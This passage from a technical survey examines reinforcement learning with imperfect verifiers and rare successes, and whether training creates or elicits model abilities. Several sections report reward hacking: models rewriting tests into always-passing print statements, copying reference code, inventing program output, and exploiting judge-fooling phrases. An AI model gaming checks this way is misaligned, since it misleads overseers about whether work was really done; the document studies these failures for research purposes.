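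Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance when they trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems. Reversing the marks for 20% of groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two, though the uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

But the experiment reversed all the marks in a group together. In an all-fail group this turns every 0 into a 1, which still produces no update, so the experiment leaves out the errors that matter most when successes are rare. Reversing the marks on 10% of individual attempts instead lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864.

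Tolerance also depends on the model. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the marks reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with accurate marks. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, which the simple theory doesn't predict. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B already got 4.8% of the questions right. That is hundreds of times the running example's rate of one success in 10,000 attempts, so its tolerance is weak evidence about tasks where success is that rare.

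### Mistakes the policy can repeat

Real overseers tend to make the same mistake each time they see the same kind of response, so a policy can learn to produce such responses. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using models that initially added decimal numbers correctly about 20% of the time. They altered an accurate verifier to also accept any response containing a chosen word.

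When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then mostly do the sum properly, reaching a final accuracy of 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code and invent the code's output, and its final accuracy was 0.6%. Gupta and Joshi report 85.6% for accurate marking.

The initial error rate didn't predict the damage. In another test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. Egashira and colleagues then removed one side of that range, so the verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers. Training went worse, probably because the remaining errors all pushed the model's answers in one direction.

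The outcome depended on how often the rewarded habit appeared at the start and whether it usually occurred with correct answers. Rare habits that occurred with wrong answers tended to die out because the honest rewards worked against them. A problem with almost no honest successes would lack that protection.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse the competition between correct work and errors that a fixed verifier always accepts. Let $h$ be the probability that the policy produces such an error, and $g_h$ the average score function over those errors. The policy gradient is then $p\,g^+ + h\,g_h$, so the ratio of errors to correct work changes at the rate

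$$\frac{d}{dt_{\text{train}}}\log\frac{h}{p} = \left\langle g_h - g^+,\; p\,g^+ + h\,g_h \right\rangle.$$

If the two vectors have the same length $L$ and cosine $c$, this equals $(h-p)(1-c)L^2$, so whichever response type was more common at the start gains share. In the running example, $h$ is 100 times $p$. By the earlier calculation, a response type that starts at 1% takes about 108 time units to reach half of all responses, while one that starts at 0.01% takes about 10,017. The errors would reach half of all responses long before the correct work had visibly improved. Once nearly every attempt earns a reward, GRPO's updates vanish and the policy stops changing.

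Language models used as judges have flaws of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. With another judge, 5 of 10 mathematics runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. These failures can't be detected from the reward alone. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes models that earned more reward from a defective verifier than other models earned from a sound one, while losing their ability to reason.

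A leaky verifier can also be nearly harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks with two test suites, one with about three tests per task and the other with about a hundred. The weaker suite inflated the reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the programs it wrongly passed had real bugs. But the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks.

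The wrong programs had little in common, and the untrained model already wrote programs like them. The wrong programs' share of the rewards didn't grow during training, so the policy apparently hadn't found a pattern to exploit. The policy also had plenty of correct programs to learn from, and training lasted only 400 steps.

### Correct work marked wrong

Rejecting correct work has a simpler effect. If the overseer rejects half of it, the observed success rate falls to $p/2$, and learning from a low start takes about twice as long. At a 90% rejection rate, it takes about ten times as long. These mistakes don't reward errors, but they can reward odd ways of avoiding rejection.

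Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case of this, a verifier that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words so that the language detector didn't classify its answers as English. Both models then learned to do the sums. But a model can't learn a topic if the overseer rejects every answer on it.

False rejections are common in practice. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected mathematics answers were correct. They had usually been rejected because of differences in language, format or notation. Fixing such errors raised accuracy after training from 51.8% to 54.5%.

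Verifier errors can also be most common where successes are rarest. One verifier without access to reference answers rejected 49% of the correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer checker that makes no errors can still reward bad reasoning. On the AIME, for example, a random guess is right once in 1,000 attempts. If the policy reasons its way to the answer once in 10,000 attempts and guesses the rest of the time, lucky guesses earn about ten times as many rewards as sound solutions.

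According to *FAPO* (2025), 20–40% of the correct responses from a range of models used flawed reasoning. The share stayed near 30% through one training run even as accuracy rose. Using Qwen3-32B to detect these responses and treating them as failures improved the final result but slowed the early gains. The paper therefore describes flawed successes as useful early in training but a hindrance later.

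Mistaken rewards seem to affect hard problems most. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) finds that the reasoning behind correct answers is poorer on problems with low initial success rates, and that it improves little on those that stay unlearned.

### When cheating is the only way to earn a reward

A policy that can't do a task honestly may still find a way to satisfy the overseer. *Kevin* (2025) trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, and its 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to replace. When no honest attempt worked, the copies were probably the only attempts in the group with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalisation amplified them. The developers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. It still cheated on some tasks by rewriting only the trivial parts, so they added stricter checks.

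Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the connection more directly by training two small models on medium and hard programming problems. The models could overwrite the tests but were not told to. In the first ten steps they often rewrote the tests, but their own programs usually failed the new versions too. They then went back to honest attempts for about 15 steps, with little success. After that, they learned to replace the tests with print statements that always pass, and this strategy came to dominate training.

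When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to cheating, but Llama-3.2-3B still did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct attempts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models turned to cheating. Because the problems stayed the same, this result is the best evidence that scarce honest reward itself encourages reward hacking. However, the models had unusually easy access to the tests, and a developer could simply remove that access.

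*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found a similar pattern in logic puzzles where the model has to infer a general rule, but the verifier checks only whether it labels the given examples correctly. Models could therefore pass by listing the labels instead of inferring the rule. They did this mostly on medium and hard puzzles, and one model started only after longer reinforcement learning.

Training a model to have good values beforehand may not prevent cheating. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), models went through such training and then through reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable tests, and they still cheated. The researchers measured cheating on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that no honest program could pass.

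### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. In 2025, Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A random reward has $t = f$, so under the theory above it should produce no learning. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and that most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025.

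One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that on a newly made benchmark only correct rewards gave consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same effect in Qwen3-8B, though weaker.

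Shao and colleagues instead pointed to clipping, which can favour whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which happened to work well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found the bias from clipping too small to explain the gains, and also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that the gains depend on whether the model is already good at the task, and supports this with results on tasks that show no sign of contamination.

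The disagreement remains open, but contamination clearly affected some of the headline results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out in a review of this work that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems. All the explanations depend on answers or methods the model can already produce readily, so random rewards are unlikely to help on problems it almost never solves.

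### Choosing an overseer for work that is hard to check

In a security review of a large program, even an expert could miss a serious flaw. A developer can make the overseer stricter, which produces more zeros, or more lenient, which produces more false rewards. The table compares two invented overseers at a success rate of 0.0001, assuming their mistakes are random.

| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
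| Correct work accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong work accepted | 1% | 0.001% |
| Attempts per reward | 99 | 25,000 |
| Rewards that are correct | 0.9% | 75% |
| $t - f$ | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Rollouts needed for a clear update | 1.3 million | 44,000 |

The last row estimates the number of rollouts needed as $q/\big(p^2(t-f)^2\big)$, where $q$ is the share of attempts that earn a reward. A perfect overseer would need 10,000 rollouts. The lenient overseer has a far higher $t-f$ than the stricter one but needs 29 times as many rollouts. Gupta and Joshi note that studies disagree about whether to maximise $t-f$ or the share of rewards that are correct. By this calculation, maximising the share of correct rewards is better when successes are rare.

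It is hard to make checking stricter by adding judges of the same kind, because they share blind spots. If each judge independently accepted 1% of wrong answers, requiring two to agree would make half the rewards correct, and requiring three would make 99% correct. But in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the votes of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. In another experiment, training a judge on its known weaknesses prevented all eight collapses, though a new search found phrases that still fooled such judges 9–31% of the time.

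The argument for tolerating flawed rewards is that they can get learning started, as *FAPO* found, and sometimes do little harm, as Zhang found. Both results come from models that also earned many valid rewards. Even when valid rewards are common, a weak judge can hurt performance. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the test suite with a language model that predicted the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

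#### Helping the overseer

An occasional careful check can help an overseer that sometimes accepts incorrect work. Moya and colleagues prove that without such checks, false acceptances can't be detected from the training record, because it would look the same if all the accepted work were correct. They propose auditing some accepted responses and using the results to push the policy away from errors and towards correct work. In their language-model experiment, this reversed a decline in correctness.

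Audits also take less work than they first appear to. In the running example, an expert who checks only accepted attempts finds a correct one about once every 101 checks instead of once every 10,000.

Egashira and colleagues rescued runs that had levelled off by switching to an accurate verifier on one step in ten. Runs that were collapsing needed it on every second step. If honest successes are very rare, even that might fail under GRPO. The accurate verifier would give 0 to every attempt in nearly every group, and when all the rewards in a group are identical, GRPO does not make cheating less likely.

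With decomposition, the overseer judges one step at a time. This helps only if steps are much easier to judge than whole solutions. A checker that wrongly rejects 1% of good steps would reject about a third of correct 40-step solutions, and a solution with a single bad step would pass whenever the checker missed that step.

Learned step checkers have been unreliable as rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe one that rewarded style so much that 43% of the policy's gain disappeared when its responses were reworded. When another checker scored whole attempts, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. Using step scores only for all-fail groups avoided the hacking seen in that study, which is encouraging for hard problems. But if almost all groups are all-fail, the step checker again provides most of the reward. Rohatgi and colleagues' method of deleting and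 retrying steps makes generation more tolerant of a checker's errors, but they did not test it as a source of rewards.

In critique, the overseer or another model points out faults before the final judgement. In experiments by Qi and colleagues on puzzles that a program could check, critique brought the 12-billion-parameter model close to the result obtained with true answers. But Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that fooled both those judges and the stronger judge used for evaluation.

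In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and the overseer decides who is right. The hope is that the overseer can spot a flawed argument more easily when the opposing model points out the flaw. Gupta and Joshi don't include debate among the ten families of remedies they compare, and the case for using it on rare successes still rests mainly on this hope.

#### Training where checking is reliable

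The remaining option is to train on work the overseer can check and hope the skill transfers. The puzzle experiments by Qi and colleagues show how well this worked for Gemma 3 4B.

| Training on puzzles with 2–3 people | Accuracy with 2–3 people | Accuracy with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 10.3% |
| One round with its own marks | 70.9% | 17.5% |
| One round with true answers | 78.4% | 21.4% |
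| One round of each, own marks first | 82.4% | 30.2% |

Reliable marks on easy puzzles doubled accuracy on hard ones, and the combination nearly tripled it, but the model still failed most of the hard puzzles. The larger puzzles follow the same rules as the smaller ones, which makes transfer easier.

Training on easy tasks can also make a model worse at other tasks if the easy ones allow shortcuts. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about what characters in a story believe. Its accuracy on that dataset rose from 49.5% to over 93%, while its accuracy on a different test of the same skill fell from 38.5% to below 33%. The answers were marked correctly, but the model could answer the questions without the intended reasoning. A developer who can't check the model's work on hard tasks can't easily tell whether training on easy ones has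 helped or hurt it.

### How the remedies for sparse reward change the risk

Remedies that help a model learn more from rare rewards also make it learn more from false ones. In a group of 16 attempts, GRPO gives a single success an advantage of 3.9, whether or not the success is real. *DAPO*'s filtering would discard the groups with no rewards and keep the 15% that have at least one, but in nearly all of those, every reward is a mistake. *Frontier Learning* gives its highest score to problems with one success in eight attempts, so it could steer training towards problems where the overseer occasionally makes mistakes.

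Novelty bonuses carry a similar danger. Giving the bonus only for accepted responses keeps the policy from earning it with nonsense, but it also rewards new ways to deceive an unreliable overseer. Partial credit adds a second target that the policy can meet without doing the task, and relabelling relies on a second judge, which can also be wrong.

Easier problems and guided attempts can reduce the risk because they raise the success rate. With a false-acceptance rate of 1%, a hint that raises the success rate from 0.01% to 30% raises the share of rewards that are correct from 1% to about 98%. The reference solution behind the hint can also help the overseer judge the attempt. But if the developer mixes in unguided attempts, as POPE does, almost all the rewards on those will still be mistakes until the skill learned with guidance transfers to them.

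When a method reuses a first success, a single mistake does more damage but is easier to catch. PrefixRL took three training prompts from each of 1,000 stored solutions, so one wrong solution would harm training repeatedly. An expert could check those 1,000 solutions once, before training starts, but couldn't check the millions of attempts that follow.

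## Does training create abilities or bring out existing ones?

Even when every reward is accurate, training that raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 attempts to nine in ten may have made an existing ability reliable, or it may have given the model an ability it lacked. Which of these happened affects how much a developer can expect from further training and what they can conclude about a model from a failed run.

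### Two claims that can be tested

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines elicitation and creation in terms of a model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within limits on sampling, search and training. Under these definitions, training elicits an ability if it makes a behaviour already in this set more reliable, and creates one if it adds a behaviour to the set.

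The distinction between creating abilities and bringing out existing ones is meaningful only if the number of attempts is limited. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* defines the boundary of a model's abilities as the problems it could solve with unlimited attempts. But a language model gives some probability to every response that its generation rules permit, so almost every problem is inside that boundary before training begins. The paper measures the boundary with 64 attempts, so its findings are about which problems a model can solve within 64 attempts.

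A testable version of this question fixes the problems, the sampling settings, the answer checker and a budget of $k$ attempts. If training only elicits existing abilities, the base model should solve every problem that the trained model solves reliably within $k$ attempts. If training creates abilities, the base model should fail on some of those problems. Increasing $k$ can reclassify an apparent case of creation as elicitation, but not the reverse.

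No value of $k$ settles the question completely, because a model can fail all $k$ attempts and still have a small success rate. Ruling out a success rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million failures in a row.

Guessing causes the opposite error by making a model look more capable than it is. A model that has narrowed an answer down to 20 equally likely candidates would guess the right one within 128 tries 99.9% of the time. Guessing usually favours the base model, because its answers vary more. A trained model that always gives the same wrong answer gains nothing from further attempts.

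### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that training brings out existing abilities comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models were mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, along with Llama-3.1-8B.

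The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts, $k$, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one of these, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. During one training run, single-attempt accuracy rose while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

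Training can make a model far more useful while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while its base model can solve 80% of them but succeeds on each of those in only 1% of attempts. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 60% and the base model 0.8%. With 256 attempts, the trained model still scores 60%, but the base model scores 74%.

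Yue and colleagues read the base models' reasoning to check whether their successes came from guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they looked at the problems each model solved in less than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. The trained model had also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but guessing doesn't seem to account for most of the successes. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a program is unlikely to pass a test suite by luck.

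Yue and colleagues conclude that current training is bounded by the base model, but their experiments support this only for the training runs they examined. Most of the mathematics models had trained on GSM8K and MATH, which are fairly easy, and GRPO learns nothing from problems whose attempts all fail, so these runs gave the models little opportunity to gain new abilities. All six training algorithms they compared also left single-attempt accuracy far below the base model's pass@256, which means the algorithms hadn't made full use of existing abilities. They did find that imitating a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

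Training can produce large gains just by bringing out abilities the model already has. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) showed this with an invented number system in which symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10. In some problems the model applies a series of operations to a known number, and in others it is given the result and must find the starting number. A model can work forwards through the operations or backwards from the end, and each method suits one kind of problem.

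Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct by imitation, one on forward solutions, one on backward solutions, and one on a random mix of both. All three solved about 80% of the short problems. The researchers then trained each copy on longer problems with reinforcement learning. The forward-only copy levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only copy at about 50%, while the mixed copy passed 95% on both kinds of problem because it had learned which method to use for which problem. They saw no new method emerge in any run.

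### Trained models that stay ahead

Other studies found that trained models outperformed their base models at every $k$ they tested. The ProRL project (2025) trained a small model for much longer than usual and reported gains on tasks where the base model had failed every attempt. The base model might still have succeeded with more attempts, as happened on the dice puzzles described earlier.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied reinforcement learning much earlier in a model's development. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and used copies saved along the way. In the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32. When they first trained the model to imitate worked solutions, subsequent reinforcement learning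 still improved single-attempt accuracy but slightly lowered pass@32.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the loss of coverage comes from the imitation phase, not from reinforcement learning. This conflicts with the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and still fell behind at large $k$. Qwen's pretraining may have included enough worked solutions to have the same effect as an imitation phase, since a related Qwen model could complete many benchmark problems from memory. The two studies also used different sampling budgets, and in many of Yue and colleagues' comparisons the trained model fell behind only at $k$ above 32.

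Small budgets can make elicitation look like creation. Suppose training multiplies every success rate by eight, and all the rates are small. Then

$$1-(1-8p)^k \;\approx\; 1-(1-p)^{8k},$$

so the trained model's pass@$k$ is about the same as the base model's pass@$8k$. The trained model is ahead at every small $k$, although it solves nothing that the base model wouldn't solve with eight times as many attempts.

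The results in *KARL* (2026), from Databricks, fit this description. Its agents, built on the base model GLM 4.5 Air, answer questions by searching large collections of documents. After three rounds of training on one task, an agent's score from a single attempt matched the base model's best of eight, and its best of two exceeded the base model's best of 16. *KARL* presents the rise at every number of attempts up to 16 as evidence of new abilities, but an eightfold gain in efficiency would produce nearly the same curve.

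*KARL* also reports that, after training, the agent partly solved 37.2% of the questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The developers had left these questions out of the training set, so the agent hadn't memorised their answers. But chance could account for some of the change. If the base model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, it has a 44% chance of failing all 16 attempts and a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in another 16, without any training.

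The developers traced the source of much of the gain by swapping parts of the agent. When an agent's record of its search gets too long, it has to summarise the record before continuing. In the experiment, one model did the searching and another wrote the summaries.

| Model that searches | Model that summarises | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 44% |
| Trained | Base | 46% |
| Base | Trained | 54% |
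| Trained | Trained | 57% |

Most of the improvement came from better summaries. A model can therefore start solving long tasks by getting better at one component, without finding a new way to solve them.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* claims most directly that training creates new abilities. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions with a search tool. They measured success within $k$ attempts of up to $T$ searches each, because more attempts can't replace a search that depends on an earlier result. For instance, an agent has to identify a film's director before it can look up the director's nationality.

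On 100 test questions of this kind, the base model solved 36.3% with one attempt and the trained model 33.5%. With 64 attempts of up to five searches each, the trained model solved 81 questions and the base model 77. Yue and colleagues found the opposite trend as the number of attempts increased. But the trained model's lead comes from solving five questions the base model missed and missing one it solved, and if training had no effect, six changes would split at least that unevenly 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems unrelated to the training, the trained model solved three that the base model missed and missed three that it solved.

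The comparison with imitation provides stronger evidence. A copy of the model that imitated expert searches on the same 200 questions solved only 73. Of the ten questions that only one of the two models solved, the reinforcement-trained model solved nine. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

Many of the questions also needed less searching than intended. When limited to one search per attempt, the base model solved 67 of the 100 questions within 64 attempts, so it must often have recalled or guessed the information it didn't look up. The paper attributes the gains to training that shifts probability towards search strategies the base model already used, which counts as elicitation under Li and Liu's definition.

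### Combining known skills

It is easier to test whether training creates abilities when researchers control what the model already knows. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught models two functions separately, without showing them the combination. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to apply one function to the output of the other, and this skill carried over to new settings. Because a pass/fail reward reinforces only successes, some early attempts at combining the functions must have succeeded. The result shows that training can turn a rare combination of known skills into a reliable and reusable one.

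Models that practise skills separately often fail to learn to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained separately on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each, but they mostly failed problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. In DELTA's bouncing-polygon experiments, however, models trained on single complications reached 60–70% success on problems that combined two.

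Training on combined problems transfers better than training on separate ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that the answer to one became an input to the other, then tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 40.3% after training on the original problems and 69.4% after training on pairs. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% and 78.4%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but that practicing those skills separately may not prepare a model to combine them.

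How skills are combined also matters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, representing each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Trained models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on, and produced trees of shapes they hadn't seen in training. They mastered shallow trees, which split the work evenly, before deep and lopsided ones. Pass@k alone wouldn't show this, because it counts solved puzzles without recording how the model solved them.

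### Rewarded problems that never improve

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* reports many cases in which a few successes weren't enough to get learning started. A problem counted as hard if the model's initial success rate was below 10%, and a hard problem counted as unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct rollout during training but still finished below 10%. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers trained each model three times and counted only problems with the same result in all three runs.

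| Model | No success in at least one run | Learned | Unlearnable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.5% | 25.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.2% | 14.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 31.6% | 21.9% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems, and the remaining problems had mixed results. About half of the problems that were consistently rewarded and consistently classified didn't improve enough to count as learned.

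To test whether these problems went unlearned because they produced too few successes, the researchers drew four times as many rollouts and built every group from one success and seven failures, reusing earlier successes where necessary. This slowed learning on the learnable problems, and the unlearnable ones still didn't improve. Training on the unlearnable problems alone, with 64 rollouts each, made little difference. Even imitating correct solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model didn't help the smallest model solve them.

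Loosening the clipping and removing the KL penalty also failed. Correct rollouts on the unlearnable problems were about as probable as those on other problems, and clipping affected them about as often. The updates from failures also did not cancel those from successes.

Training on the other problems first and adding the unlearnable ones later did not help. The researchers then asked GPT-5 to write similar problems and split the originals into sub-problems. The model learned the sub-problems easily but made only slight progress on the originals, which the researchers attribute to repeated practice on the same problems.

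The gradients from successes on unlearnable problems had little in common with those from the rest of the training set, or even with those from the similar problems that GPT-5 wrote. By the earlier calculation, training on anything else could therefore do little to improve performance on these problems.

The reasoning behind their correct answers was also poor. One problem asked for the volume of a region. The model described the region as a flat square, gave it an area of 256, and divided by eight for no valid reason to get 32, the correct answer. Rewarding such an attempt teaches nothing that would work on another problem. Many of the correct answers may therefore have been correct by luck, although this doesn't explain why imitating the larger model's solutions failed.

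"Unlearnable" describes the outcome of a particular run. A problem still counts as unlearnable if performance on it improves from 1% to 9%. With longer training, performance on some of these problems improved sharply but fell on the validation problems, which suggests memorisation. The researchers propose more pretraining on relevant data as a remedy. Versions of a Llama model with 20 billion tokens of such training had more similar gradients on hard problems, but the researchers didn't test whether those versions could then learn the problems.

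### Two attempts to reconcile the findings

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer because the effect of training depends on what the base model can already do. (This is a different Qu from the lead author of *POPE*.) The paper measures two things for each problem. Full-solution support is how often the base model produces a complete correct solution, estimated by pass@k at the largest affordable $k$. Primitive coverage is how well it carries out the component skills when someone tells it which one to use. If $q_j$ is its accuracy on skill $j$, then

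$$c = \min_j q_j,$$

because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution. The two measures together predict what training will do:

- If both are high, training amplifies solutions that the model already produces.
- If the skills are present but complete solutions are rare, the model is composition-limited, and reward alone may not get training started.
- If both are low, the model is acquisition-limited and first has to learn the missing skills.

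If a model solves a problem but seems to lack the necessary skills, Qu questions the measurement. The model may be using another method, a memorised answer or a shortcut.

Qu tested the idea on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Applying them in that order turns 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Each test problem combined two to four operations and used both kinds. Qu gave three small models different amounts of imitation training and then trained them all with the same GRPO procedure. The table shows how often each model solved new combinations in a single attempt, before and after GRPO.

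| Earlier practice | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving digits only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| Both operations separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
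| The same, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The clearest result is in the fourth row. All three models could carry out each operation almost perfectly but never combined them correctly in testing, and two of the three learned nothing from reward.

Gemma learned even though it had failed all 64 attempts on each of the 150 test problems. According to the records, it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, or roughly one success in 20,000 attempts. At that rate, there was a 64% chance that all 9,600 test attempts would fail. A model can therefore show no sign of an ability in a fairly large test and still succeed often enough to learn.

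Qu's account fits much of the other evidence. In Yue and colleagues' study, training mostly amplified solutions the models already had, while Yuan and colleagues' models were composition-limited. DELTA's HAS problems also look composition-limited, and on those problems partial credit provided a signal that pass/fail rewards did not.

The unlearnable problems fit this account less well. The models sometimes solved them and easily learned their sub-problems, so the account would seem to predict amplification. Qu's procedure calls for reading some of the successful solutions, which might have exposed the invalid reasoning, but in that case the two measurements aren't enough without an overseer who can judge the reasoning. Qu also acknowledges that the experiments don't show that measuring primitive coverage improves on predictions from full-solution support alone.

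The other account starts from a formula. Li and Liu treat training as a compromise between earning reward and staying close to the base model $p_0$, as in physical systems that balance energy against disorder. With reward $R$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away, the best policy is

$$q^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

When rewards are 0 or 1, this multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$:

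$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. A success rate of 0.01% becomes 69%, while a rate of one in a trillion becomes about one in 45 million. A rate of exactly zero stays at zero. A sudden jump in success can therefore come entirely from reweighting responses the base model already produced.

Li and Liu divide training into four regimes:

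| Regime | Starting point | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The model often behaves as desired | Makes the behaviour stable |
| Tail reweighting | Successes are rare but appear with enough samples | Makes them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | Success needs a series of unlikely intermediate steps | Needs search, step rewards, tools or similar help |
| Unsupported | The model gives the behaviour no probability | Needs new information or a different model |

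Li and Liu count the first two regimes as elicitation. Creation begins in the third, when training changes which attempts the model can produce. They argue that the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning doesn't determine whether training creates abilities or elicits them, since imitation can pass on solutions found by search, and reinforcement learning may only amplify abilities the model already has.

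Yue and colleagues' results fit tail reweighting, and partial credit on HAS looks like barrier crossing. However, which regime a task appears to be in depends on the sampling budget. Gemma succeeded once in 20,000 samples, so a developer who took 1,000 would probably see no successes and infer a barrier, while one who took a million would probably see enough to recognize a tail.

The formula also treats each problem separately, but training on one problem can change how a model does on others. The star-graph model that trained only on small graphs, for example, learned to solve large ones without earning any reward on them, through parameters that both sizes share. *KARL* also made progress on questions it hadn't trained on. The formula fails in the opposite way on the unlearnable problems, where rewarded responses did not become common. Li and Liu, whose paper contains no experiments, accept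 that the dynamics of optimisation matter and that the formula doesn't describe them.

The two sides disagree partly because they count different things as an ability. In the earlier example of a 40-step solution, increasing the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% raises the overall success rate from about one in 7,500 to one in 8. Someone who tests whole problems would call this a new ability, while someone who tests single steps would say the model could already do each one. Both descriptions are accurate, so it is unclear what "training created an ability" means unless the writer specifies whether the ability is a step, a method or a complete solution.

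### What a flat training run says about ability

If a model's reward stays at zero throughout training, that combination of policy, reward and sampling budget didn't produce learning, but the model may still have the ability. Two of Qu's models could perform each of the two operations separately and still finished training with no successes. After 100 demonstrations of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 6.4% of attempts, and the same reinforcement learning then raised this to 45.2%.

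This is the clearest case here of a few demonstrations succeeding where reward alone had failed. Similarly, in Razin and colleagues' earlier experiment, supervised training on 1% of the labelled examples was enough to make reinforcement learning effective.

In Qu's experiment, the same 100 demonstrations did nothing for any of the three models that had never practised the adding operation. The demonstrations worked only for models that already had both component skills, so they probably taught those models how to combine the skills rather than the skills themselves.

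With 300 demonstrations, models that had never practised the adding operation by itself learned to use it within combinations, although they still failed when asked to perform it alone. Success after many demonstrations is therefore weaker evidence that the ability was there beforehand. The failure also means that testing a skill by itself can miss an ability that the model uses in context.

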